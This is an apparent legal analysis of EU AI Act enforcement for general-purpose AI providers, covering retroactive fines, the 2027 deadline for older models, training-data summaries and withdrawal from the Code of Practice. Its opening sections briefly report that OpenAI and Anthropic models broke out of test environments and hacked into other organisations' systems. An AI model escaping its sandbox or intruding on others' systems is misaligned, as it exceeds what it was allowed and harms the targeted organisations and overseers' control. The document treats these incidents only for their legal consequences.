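| 9: serious incidents | Did it report quickly and give the relevant information? | Article 55(1)(c), if the incident was "serious" |

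Under Scannell's reading, none of the duties in the last column would apply to a model that was not on the market. If the answers were unfavourable, the company would have broken its commitments without infringing Article 55. Uuk reports that an open letter to EU leaders from the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others asks for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code. The Commission can enforce a Code commitment only to the extent that a duty in the Act supports it.

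The entry for cybersecurity is debatable because Article 55(1)(d) requires protection "for" the model and its infrastructure, which fits an attack on the company better than an attack by its own model. The Code covers both, since its security measures include sandboxes. The Commission could argue that a model that breaks out has also defeated the security of the infrastructure it was running on. It would have a stronger case under Article 55(1)(b), because its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address.

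Whether an incident must be reported depends on the harm it causes. Breaking into a platform for AI models does not obviously cause any of the harms that make an incident "serious" under the Act, although exposing customers' personal data might breach EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is easier to apply, and the Commission reads the Act as covering such breaches too.

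Both companies informed the Commission before telling the public, which helps them. Whether they met the five-day limit depends on when each first suspected that its model was involved. The AI Office's dissatisfaction with their documents could also matter, because Commitment 9 and Article 55(1)(c) both require "relevant information" and not just a prompt notice. A company that reports an incident to the Commission does not thereby accept that the Act applies to that incident.

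A company that believes its testing falls outside the Act still takes a risk if it refuses to answer a formal request from the Commission. The Commission needs to know which models were involved, whether they were on the market and who was affected before it can decide whether Article 2(8) applies. It would probably be entitled to ask for those facts, and could fine a company for a misleading reply even if the test turned out to be exempt.

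## Can a company be fined for failings in the first year, before the Commission had powers?

The Commission probably cannot fine a company for a failing that ended before 2 August 2026, even though the duties in Articles 53 and 55 already applied. It can fine a company whose failing continued past that date, but probably only for the time since then. The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on either point.

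The answer matters to companies that released models without a summary of their training content, and to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models hacked into other organisations' systems before the Commission's powers began.

### Why the duties came first

Under Article 113(b) of the Act, the chapter containing Articles 53 and 55 applied from 2 August 2025. So did the chapter on penalties, except for the fines in Article 101. The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and require changes are in a different chapter, which applied from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026.

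Recital 179 says the duties started early because of the rapid pace of general-purpose AI, but it does not explain why fines came a year later. One reason may be that the Commission needed time to set up a procedure. It adopted the Procedural Regulation only on 20 July 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine.

From 2 August 2025, the Commission could classify a model as having systemic risk and accept or reject a company's arguments against that classification (European Commission's Guidelines, paragraph 107). This was its one power in the first year, and it could not fine a company that ignored the resulting duties under Article 55. Paragraph 115 states that the Commission "cannot take any enforcement actions" in that year, but adds that this does not affect whether the duties apply.

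### Three versions of the good-faith assurance

The Commission told signatories that it would be lenient if they did not implement the whole Code at once. Its website has three versions of this assurance, each on a different question-and-answer page.

| Page | On commitments under the Code | On the Act |
|---|---|---|
| About the Code | The AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" | It "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" |
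| About the Guidelines | The same | No assurance |
| About signing the Code | The Office "will not necessarily" treat their commitments as broken | No assurance |

The European Commission's page about the Code gives signatories the most reassurance because it covers both broken commitments and infringements of the Act, which are what the Commission can fine. Under the page about signing, the AI Office can still decide that a particular signatory has broken its commitments.

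The European Commission seems to have published the firm wording and the "not necessarily" wording at about the same time and never reconciled them. The dates do not support a later change from the first to the second. The Commission's page about signing asks companies to sign before 1 August and describes the Code as published "only recently", so its text seems to date from July 2025. An early copy of the Commission's main page on the Code already links to the signing page. The firm wording is still online, on a page last updated on 20 July 2026.

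Lawyers and journalists mostly reported the firm version. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI guide ‘leaves key questions unresolved’*, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of William Fry understood that the AI Office would support signatories that fell short, not penalise them. *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) quoted a source as saying that signatories did not have to comply fully by 2 August 2025. *What a grace period for AI companies means* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission at first denied there was a grace period, then confirmed one later that July, after internal documents and private meetings had shown that the period was meant to encourage companies to sign.

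Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Scannell and Moore also warned of a two-tier system that shielded signatories and left other companies at immediate legal risk. This overstates the difference in exposure to fines, because the Commission could not fine anyone in the first year. However, non-signatories had no written assurance to rely on afterwards.

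### What the AI Office did in the first year

The AI Office had to rely on cooperation. In paragraph 113 of the Guidelines, the Commission asked companies that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It promised to give particular consideration to companies that had never released a systemic-risk model before. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision up to August 2026 as "very cooperative".

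The Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, halfway through the first year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July, signatories and the Office discussed how to implement specific measures in the Copyright chapter and the Safety and Security chapter.

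Until August 2026, the Commission also needed a company's consent to access its models. In May 2026, it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it would like a similar arrangement for Anthropic's Mythos, but Anthropic had not yet agreed (Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026)).

A company that told the Office about its problems during that year has good evidence that it acted in good faith. The Office also has a dated record of what the company had not yet done, which could count against the company if it then let those problems continue.

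### A failing that ended before 2 August 2026

Paragraph 115 of the Guidelines says the Commission will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. That description doesn't cover a company that fixed its failing in July, which suggests that the Commission planned not to fine companies for failings they had fixed before that date.

But the sentence cannot cover every company that risks a fine, because read literally it would also exempt a company that complied on 2 August and infringed the Act in October. The Guidelines are also not binding, so the answer depends mainly on the Act and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

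The Commission could rely on Article 101, which allows a fine if a provider "infringed" the Act and does not require the infringement to have happened after August 2026. The duties were binding in the first year, so a company that ignored them infringed the Act. The legislators had also published the grounds for fines and their ceiling in July 2024, so companies had notice of the penalty.

The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), a case about a steel cartel. The Commission had fined the company under a regulation adopted after the cartel ended, for infringing a treaty that had since expired. The Court upheld the fine because the treaty had clearly defined both the infringement and the penalty before the conduct took place. Companies could not expect a change in the legal basis to let them escape punishment.

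That case also shows the weakness in the Commission's position. The old treaty already allowed fines when the cartel was operating, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act did not apply to anyone in the first year of the Act's duties. Under Article 49 of the Charter, a court may not impose a heavier penalty than the one "applicable at the time" of the offence. If that rule covers fines under the Act, as seems likely, a court would have to compare a fine of up to 3% of turnover with no fine at all. Companies could foresee that fines would apply, but only from August 2026.

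The company could also argue from the wording of Article 113 that the exception for Article 101 would be pointless if the Commission could wait a year and then fine the same conduct. This argument is a little weaker than the one based on the Charter, because the exception would still have given the Commission time to prepare. The Charter argument should be enough in most cases.

Article 10 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation does not change this. It gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, with no exception for conduct before August 2026, but a time limit only restricts a power granted elsewhere. An implementing regulation also could not extend Article 101 to conduct that the Act leaves out.

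If a signatory reported a serious incident six weeks late, in April 2026, the failing ended when it made the report. Other failings, such as a missing copyright policy or an inadequate risk assessment, continue until the company corrects them.

This distinction could decide part of any case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies disclosed their incidents in July 2026, so the break-ins fell within the first year. A company whose only failing was a badly isolated test environment that it repaired at once could object to a fine on this ground, and also argue that the Act does not cover testing. The Commission would have a safer case if it relied on a failing that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that still omitted the danger, or on a misleading answer to one of its later requests.

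The rule against retroactive penalties limits fines, but it should not prevent the Commission from asking what a company did in the first year. The Commission may need that information to assess whether the company complies now.

### A failing that continued after 2 August 2026

The Commission can fine a company for non-compliance from 2 August 2026 onwards, even if the failing began earlier. It is uncertain whether the first year counts towards the duration of the infringement, which Article 101 requires the Commission to consider when it sets the fine.

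Suppose a company releases a model on 1 September 2025 but does not publish its training summary until 1 December 2026. The Commission could argue that the infringement lasted 15 months, because the duty applied throughout. The company would argue that only the last four months count, because the Commission had no powers before then.

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, on the equivalent rule in the European Convention on Human Rights, support the company:

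- In *Veeber v. Estonia (No. 2)* (2003), a court had convicted a man of a continuing tax offence and included conduct from before the law made it a crime in his circumstances. The European Court found a violation.
- In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), the court allowed a conviction for continuing domestic abuse that had begun before the offence existed. The earlier acts were already crimes under other provisions.

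The first year under the AI Act is closer to *Veeber*, because breaches in that year were unlawful but could not lead to a fine. Both cases concerned criminal convictions, and the EU courts might apply the rule less strictly to a company's administrative fine. Even so, the Commission would be wise to count from 2 August 2026, since it would lose little by doing so in a long case.

The earlier months could still be relevant to intention or negligence. A company that had known since 2025 that its summary was missing could hardly call the omission in December 2026 an oversight. But the Commission would find it harder to defend a decision that excluded the first year from the duration of the infringement and still raised the fine because of that year.

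### Can a signatory rely on the assurance?

A signatory could also argue that the Commission promised not to hold the first year against it. EU law protects such an expectation only if it rests on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source, as the Court of Justice held in *HGA* (2013), a state aid case.

The firm version meets some of these conditions. The Commission published it on its website and said without qualification that the AI Office "will not reproach" signatories for violating the Act. If Bertuzzi is right that the grace period was an incentive to sign, the Commission also intended companies to act on it.

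The Commission could answer that:

- the three versions were not consistent, and a careful company would have noticed "not necessarily" on the page that explained how to sign
- the assurance covers companies that did not implement everything "immediately after signing", which does not obviously include one that had done nothing ten months later
- the same page warned that the Commission would enforce full compliance with fines from 2 August 2026.

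After the warning, no signatory could reasonably believe that the assurance still protected it, so the assurance is no defence for a failing that continued after that date. For a failing that ended earlier, the assurance is a useful fallback if the Charter argument fails, at least for a company that was visibly working on its measures.

The assurance is also limited to "commitments". Its wording covers a company's failure to finish its cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6, but probably not a failure to publish a training summary, because the Code contains no commitment to publish one.

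### How long the Commission has

Under Article 10 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or the company repeats it, the five years run from the day it stops. Under Article 12, the period starts on the next working day.

The period starts again whenever the Commission takes a step to investigate the conduct, for example by requesting information or access to the model, inviting the company to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. However often the period restarts, the Commission must impose the fine within ten years, not counting time when its decision is before the EU courts.

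The table shows how these rules apply to the company that released its model on 1 September 2025 without a training summary, depending on whether it publishes the summary before or after the Commission's powers begin.

| Step | Summary published 1 June 2026 | Summary published 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years end, if the Commission does nothing | Early June 2031 | Early December 2031 |
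| Commission requests information on 1 March 2028, so five new years end | Early March 2033 | Early March 2033 |
| Commission opens proceedings on 1 February 2032, so five new years would end | Early February 2037 | Early February 2037 |
| Ten-year limit, which comes first | Early June 2036 | Early December 2036 |

In the first column, the Commission would have until June 2036 to impose a fine, but it would probably lack the power to do so because the failing ended before Article 101 applied. In the second column, it could fine the company for the four months from August to December 2026.

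A request sent while the failing continues does not change these dates. In the second column, the five years would not yet have begun in October 2026, so a request sent then would have had nothing to restart. To restart the five years, a request would also have to concern the conduct in question, so a question about incident reporting should not give the Commission more time to pursue a missing training summary.

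Excluding the time spent in court proceedings matters most if a court annuls a fine because of a procedural mistake. If the case took three years, the Commission would have three more years to correct the mistake and adopt a new decision.

### The training summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3

The best-documented failings of the first year concern the public training summary under Article 53(1)(d). OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began to apply. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models in early December.

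None of them had a proper summary by 9 December, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). OpenAI had published one sentence, stating that the training data included public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Google had listed broad types of source, and Mistral had included a short section in its technical documentation. The AI Office's template requires much more, including the most heavily crawled domain names.

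The duty to publish a summary comes only from the Act, so Open Future was mistaken when it also argued that the three companies had committed to publishing one by signing the Code. The mistake makes little difference to the case against the companies. A missing summary is the clearest kind of infringement because proving it requires no judgement about what is "adequate".

OpenAI and Google still had no training data summaries in March 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggests that the companies were exploiting a "legal gray area" between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. It also found that small open-source teams had published good summaries, which makes it hard to argue that the task was impractical.

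The large companies published summaries as the enforcement deadline approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's powers began. It gives 11 December 2025 as the date GPT-5.2 went on the EU market, so the summary was more than seven months late. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro was also public by July. Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Google's summary answered only three of the template's six questions about data sources.

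The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin (AIAL) keeps a list of these documents and grades them from A+ to F. The grades in the table come from its *GPAI Training Transparency* and are the researchers' own assessments, not legal findings.

| Model | On the market | Training summary | Grade for transparency | Grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None listed | – | – |
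| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Dated 30 July 2026 | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Public by July 2026 | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Published, date unclear | C | C |

AIAL does not list a summary for GPT-5 among the 80 it has found or the 46 it considers missing. The summary for GPT-5.2 does not seem to cover GPT-5, because OpenAI states there that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model and that the information applies to GPT-5.2 and later releases. If GPT-5 needs its own summary and has none, the failing has continued past 2 August 2026 and the Commission can fine OpenAI for it. OpenAI might reply that GPT-5 was developed from a model that was on the market before August 2025, which would give it until August 2027 to comply.

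OpenAI and Google would say that they ended the failing just in time for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Whether they did depends on how detailed their summaries are, because Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed" one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 lists only types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources, in the space for domain names.

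If the Commission decides that the summary dated 30 July is not detailed enough, the infringement would have continued into the period when fines are possible. The Commission would have to consider that the template was new and that most providers completed it in a similar way, so a large fine is unlikely at first. It could instead request a fuller summary under Article 93 and fine a company that refused.

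AIAL, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is now investigating whether companies comply with the duty to publish summaries. The investigation could also cover newer models. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it accepts that Sol may not need a separate one if Luna is its base model. Both models are recent enough that any breach would have occurred largely or wholly after the Commission gained its powers.

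## What does the August 2027 deadline mean for models already on the market?

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make a model comply with the AI Act if it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Until then, the Commission should not be able to fine them for that model's failure to comply. The 2027 deadline can also cover new versions of an older model, because the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model.

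Signing the Code does not bring the August 2027 deadline forward. A signatory has probably promised to do some things for its older models sooner, but breaking that promise would not infringe Article 53 or 55 before then.

### The deadline in Article 111(3)

Under Article 111(3) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers of these older models "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. The July 2026 amendments did not change this deadline. Article 1(39) of the amending regulation replaced paragraph 2 of Article 111 and added a paragraph 4, on marking AI-generated content, but kept paragraph 3 as it was. The longer delays in the Digital Omnibus, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems and not to general-purpose models.

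The deadline covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". That should include the duty under Article 52 to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, as well as the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline model by model. Read very literally, Article 111(3) gives the extra time to providers, so a company with one older model might claim it for all its models. That reading can't be right, because the duties that began in August 2025 would then have applied only to providers with no older model.

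A company that does nothing until June 2027 and complies in July has still met the August deadline. A fine for starting late would therefore have a weak legal basis, even though the words "necessary steps" could be read to mean that companies have to start early.

### One pre-training run, one model

In section 2.2 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", which builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. Paragraph 109 applies Article 111(3) to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

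Suppose a company makes three releases:

- Model A comes from a pre-training run that began in November 2024. The company releases it in the EU on 1 May 2025.
- Model B comes from a new run that began in June 2025. The company releases it on 1 December 2025.
- Model A.2 is Model A with further training on new data. The company releases it on 1 March 2026.

Model B has to comply from the day of its release. Model A.2 came out three months later but has until August 2027, because it is based on the older training run. Calling Model B "A.3" would not have given the company the same extra time, because the model would still have come from a new training run.

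A model qualifies for the August 2027 deadline only if some version of it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, regardless of when its training run finished. If the company had finished a run in June 2025 but released nothing from it in the EU until October, Article 111(3) would not apply.

The rule is stricter when another company modifies the model. The Commission regards that company as the provider of the modified model if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this applies if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training Model A took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A different company that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to modify Model A in 2026 would therefore become a provider and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates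 published by Commission* (2025), would have to comply immediately. The original company could use the same amount of computing power on Model A.2 and keep the August 2027 deadline.

The Commission considered treating both companies alike. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* points out that the Commission's earlier working documents also applied the one-third test to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft Guidelines with the final text, likewise notes that under the draft, a company could have created a new model by changing its own.

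Distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is one case that remains difficult. The Commission mentions distillation and the merging of two models' weights as reasons for defining "model" broadly, but it does not explain what happens when a company combines an old training run with a new one. If the smaller model has its own foundational run on a large amount of data, the company would have trouble claiming the older model's deadline.

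### Is the lifecycle rule a loophole?

Lawyers have mostly called the rule unclear rather than a loophole. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025), written after the Guidelines, says it is uncertain whether enforcement for a modified version of an older model starts in August 2026 or August 2027. Clifford Chance thinks the Guidelines support the later date when a provider modifies its own model, but give only partial answers.

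On that point the Commission's position seems clearer than either firm suggests, because paragraph 109 refers directly to the lifecycle rule. The Commission does not appear to have explained publicly why a company should keep the later date no matter how much it changes its model.

The rule can have odd results when a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold after its release. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold of 10^25, and released it in June 2025. In 2026, further training adds 4 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. On the Commission's reading, the company would still have until August 2027 to assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

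A critic could also cite recital 97, which refers to models being modified or fine-tuned "into new models". The Commission applies that sentence to changes by other companies, but the recital makes no such distinction. Article 111(3) is also an exception to the normal starting date, and the EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly.

The best argument for the Commission's reading comes from the neighbouring paragraph, Article 111(2), under which an older high-risk AI system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. When the legislators rewrote that paragraph in July 2026, a year after the Guidelines appeared, they kept this condition but did not add the same one for general-purpose models.

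Even if a court rejected the Commission's reading, a company that had followed the Guidelines would have a good defence against a fine, because the Commission would have to argue that the company was negligent to rely on the Commission's own interpretation. A dispute is more likely to be about the facts, such as whether GPT-5 is based on a model that was already on the market.

The AI Office can check this in a signatory's Model Report, which under Measure 7.1 of the Code describes how the company developed the model and how it differs from the company's other models. The Office can ask other companies for the same information. In any case, the advantage is temporary, because every version of an older model has to comply by 2 August 2027.

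### What providers do not have to do for older models

A provider may not be able to undo how it trained an older model. It might have collected web pages in 2023 without checking for copyright opt-outs and kept no record of which pages it used. Removing the influence of those pages could require retraining the model from scratch or "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer reflects particular data.

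Paragraph 111 of the Guidelines does not require retraining or unlearning where:

- it is not possible for things the provider did in the past
- some of the information about the training data is not available
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify these gaps in both its copyright policy and its public training summary. The European Commission adds in its questions and answers on the summary that the provider must first make its "best efforts" to find the missing information. The provider should at least explain what is missing and why it could not reconstruct it, because saying only that old records are unavailable would probably not be enough.

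The exception does not excuse the provider from having a copyright policy or publishing a summary, and it does not cover the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. It would also be a weak justification for missing information about the data added to Model A.2 in 2026, when the company knew what it would have to document. If that data differs from Model A's, Model A.2 needs its own summary, which can cover only the new data and refer to the summary for Model A.

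Nor does the exception protect a company from copyright claims, because the Guidelines concern only the AI Act.

### Does a signature bring the deadline forward?

The Code's commitments do not exempt older models or set a separate starting date for them. The deadline's effect on them depends on how each commitment describes its timing.

The Safety and Security chapter ties several commitments to the date a model is placed on the market. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before that date and complete its Model Report by then. Because the chapter uses the Act's definitions, the date is that of the model's first release in the EU. Model A was released in May 2025, two months before the Code existed. Its provider made its commitments in August, so it cannot have breached them by failing to act before the release.

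Other promises apply throughout a model's lifecycle, or for as long as a signatory is "making available" the model, which under the Act includes continuing to supply it. A signatory promises to:

- keep offering a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2)
- monitor the model after release (Measure 3.5)
- maintain safety and cybersecurity protections (Commitments 5 and 6)
- report serious incidents (Commitment 9).

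These promises can apply to Model A as well as Model B. A signatory could object that the Code is for demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and that the signatory has no compliance to demonstrate for Model A until August 2027. One of the chapter's recitals partly supports this objection, because signatories agree in it to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. But under the same recital, the interpretation should also serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. Ignoring a dangerous model for two years because of its release date would not serve that purpose. The continuing promises therefore probably apply to Model A from signature, subject to the time the European Commission allows new signatories to implement them.

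Model A.2 is a harder case. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated Model Report must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. An update requires an existing report, and the signatory never had to write one for Model A, so it could argue that the measure does not apply. It would be safer to carry out the assessment anyway, since further training may have created risks that nobody has examined.

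The burden should shrink as models age. Commitment 6 on cybersecurity no longer applies once a more capable model is freely downloadable, and the six-monthly updates to Model Reports apply only to a signatory's most capable models.

The Copyright chapter is less explicit about models already on the market. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, it concerns the copyright policy for models that signatories "place on the Union market". That phrase could mean only new releases or every model a company sells. The difference matters little, because a signatory with any new model already needs a policy.

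### Can a breach matter before August 2027?

Breaking a commitment that concerns only an older model has no direct effect under the Act before the deadline. On the reasoning in paragraph 98 of the Guidelines, commitments matter for compliance only once the Act's duties apply, which for older models would be 2 August 2027. For example, if an older model contributed to a death in January 2027 and the signatory never reported it, the signatory would break Commitment 9 but would not infringe Article 55(1)(c).

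The breach could still cause problems for a newer model. The Guidelines allow a company to use one copyright policy for all its models. If its crawler ignored opt-outs while collecting data for Model A.2, the Commission could use this as evidence that the company was not applying the policy it needed for Model B. An attack on servers that host both models could also reveal that Model B's infrastructure was inadequately protected.

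The Commission could also ask about Model A to assess Model B, or to find out whether Model A.2 qualifies for the later date. It could fine a company for giving a false date for its pre-training run in reply to a formal request, even if the company had no other duties for that model yet.

If the failing continues after the deadline, the earlier breach may help show negligence. Like the first year without enforcement powers, the time before the deadline would probably not count towards the infringement itself.

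The table applies the dates in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* to the company's three releases. The dates for Model A.2 depend on the lifecycle rule.

| Model | Pre-training run began | Released in the EU | Duties apply | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | November 2024 | 1 May 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
| A.2 (old but updated) | November 2024 | 1 March 2026 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
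| B (new) | June 2025 | 1 December 2025 | From 1 December 2025 | From 2 August 2026 |

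## What changes when a company withdraws from the Code?

A company that withdraws from the Code no longer has to keep the Code's commitments, but every duty in Articles 53 and 55 still applies to it. It also remains liable for infringements it committed before withdrawing. It then has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office.

### How a company leaves

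On its page about signing the Code, the European Commission says a signatory may withdraw "at any time". It specifies no notice period, asks for no reasons and does not explain when a withdrawal takes effect. The Act does not regulate withdrawal.

The withdrawal procedure is clearer for the EU's 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company leaves that code by emailing a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed. A company leaving the General-Purpose AI Code would be sensible to do the same, and to state the withdrawal date and the chapters it is leaving.

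The withdrawal date can decide whether the company broke a commitment. Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a death, which gives it until 11 March to report. If it withdraws on 5 March without having reported, it has probably not broken its commitment to the ten-day deadline, but it has if it withdraws on 15 March and still hasn't reported. In both cases it must report "without undue delay" under Article 55(1)(c), so it gains very little by leaving early.

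Customers may not find out when a company left the Code. The European Commission updates its public list of signatories as it confirms signatures, but the list has no dates and includes no commitment to announce departures.

### What ends and what continues

A company that withdraws loses the benefits of signing, including the Commission's promise to focus its supervision on adherence to the Code. It would presumably also lose any seat on the Signatory Taskforce, since only signatories can join. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that the taskforce can comment on guidance documents separately from the AI Office's public consultations. A former signatory could still respond to those consultations.

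The table compares some of a signatory's promises with what the Act requires after it leaves.

| Subject | As a signatory | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A death involving a systemic-risk model | Report within 10 days | Report without undue delay |
| Testing a systemic-risk model | Independent external evaluation, with two exceptions | State-of-the-art evaluation, by internal or external testers |
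| Model Report | Send to the AI Office by release | No automatic duty, but the AI Office expects proactive reporting |
| Questions from companies building on the model | Normally answer within 14 days | Provide the necessary information, with no fixed deadline |
| Safeguards during development | Keep them in place before release | Probably no duty until release |
| Public training summary | No commitment | Publish it, as before |

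Some of the Code's commitments overlap with legal duties that still apply after a company withdraws. For example, signatories promise to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but Article 54 of the AI Act already requires the EU representative of a foreign provider to keep a copy for that long.

Withdrawal does not undo an earlier infringement, because the grounds for a fine in Article 101 do not depend on whether a company has signed the Code. The Act also does not entitle a company to take back documents it has filed. The European Commission says the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025, and all of it remains available as evidence.

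A company's old documents could become more damaging after it leaves the Code. If the company described a safeguard as necessary in its 2026 Framework and dropped it in 2027, the Commission could ask what had changed. The company would also have trouble calling a measure impractical after following it for a year.

It is less clear whether a former signatory can still ask for a smaller fine. Paragraph 96 of the Guidelines allows credit for commitments a company has "implemented". If the company was keeping its commitments at the time of the infringement, it should still be able to ask, because leaving later does not change what it did. For an infringement after it left, it could only point to good practices it had chosen to continue.

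### Complying without the Code

A company that withdraws from the Code needs alternative adequate means of compliance from the day it leaves. The Commission makes allowances for signatories that need time to implement the Code, but not for companies that are withdrawing, so a company should have its explanation of how it will comply ready before it sends its withdrawal notice.

A company that withdraws from the Code has to report and explain its measures like any other non-signatory, for instance in a gap analysis. The European Commission warns that the AI Office may need more detail about changes to a model throughout its lifecycle. A company that updates its models every few weeks could find this a considerable burden.

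The gap analysis would be easier for a former signatory than for Meta, because the former signatory has already described its practices in the Code's terms. If it left because of one measure and still follows the rest, the analysis could be short.

Some companies might withdraw from the Code but continue to follow all of it. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to providers that "adhere" to a code and do not mention signatures, so such a company could argue that it does not need to show an alternative means of compliance. The Commission, however, treats signing as how a provider adheres to the Code. The disagreement would have little practical effect, since the company would show the AI Office the same measures either way.

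A company that leaves the Code could be better off once a harmonised standard exists, because complying with the standard would give it a presumption of conformity that it did not have as a signatory.

### Leaving one chapter

In its answer on withdrawal, the Commission refers to a signature to the Code and does not mention individual chapters. But companies can sign chapters separately and at any time, so a company that wanted to drop one could withdraw completely and sign the others again, even if it could not withdraw from that chapter alone. It would lose the Code's benefits only for the duties in the chapter it dropped.

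PYMNTS reported in July 2025 that AI developers had asked to pick parts of the Code, while many in the creative industries feared that signatories would opt out of the Copyright chapter. Only xAI has signed without that chapter, but other signatories could use their right to withdraw to drop it later. They would still need a policy for respecting rights holders' opt-outs under Article 53(1)(c), but would no longer be promising rights holders a contact point for complaints.

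The Commission does not appear to let companies opt out of a single commitment. A company that objects only to external evaluation would have to choose between giving up all ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter and remaining a signatory in breach of one. If its own testing is good, remaining is usually the better choice, because it then has to justify only that departure rather than its whole approach to systemic risk.

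### Declining to sign an updated Code

The AI Office's first review of the Code is due by about July 2027. A signatory that declines to sign an updated text has not withdrawn, but it is uncertain how much its old signature would still benefit the company.

The Commission's adequacy assessment covers the 2025 text of the Code. If the Commission approved a new version and stopped treating the old one as adequate, a company that kept to the old version would need alternative means of compliance for whatever had changed. If the Commission left the first assessment in place, the company could keep relying on the old version. The Commission does not seem to have said which it would do.

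A new version of the Code might cut the deadline for reporting a death from ten days to five. A company that had signed only the old version and reported on day eight would have kept its promise. The Commission could cite the new limit as evidence that eight days was an undue delay, but the company could reasonably reply that the Commission had previously accepted ten.

If a company refuses an update, the meaning of the old text can still change, because the AI Office can issue guidance on the existing Code without asking anyone to sign again. It did this for the commitment on allocating responsibility for risk.

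### Staying on the list without complying

A company that quietly stops following the Code gains little from remaining a signatory, because signing alone does not lead to lighter supervision or count in its favour when a fine is set. The company would still need another way to comply with the AI Act, and it would continue to breach its commitments.

A company that stayed in the Code but stopped following some of its measures would also face a risk that a company outside the Code does not. If the Commission formally asked whether it was following a particular measure, falsely answering yes could lead to a fine. The company would do better to withdraw, or to tell the AI Office which measures it has dropped and what it does instead.

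The Commission does not appear to have published a procedure for removing a signatory that no longer complies. It could presumably take the company's name off its website, but the Act does not list removal as a penalty.

### Withdrawing during an investigation

Withdrawing from the Code after the Commission has requested information is unlikely to help a company. Suppose a signatory releases a systemic-risk model on 1 October 2026. Its own staff did all the testing, although neither of the exceptions to the Code's external evaluation requirement applied. On 2 November, the Commission requests the test results under Article 91 and sets a deadline of 1 December. The company withdraws from the Code on 16 November.

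The company still has to answer the request by 1 December. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to prepare legal review and accuracy checks for such requests. The AI Office also still has the Model Report, and the main legal question is still whether the internal testing met the standard in Article 55(1)(a).

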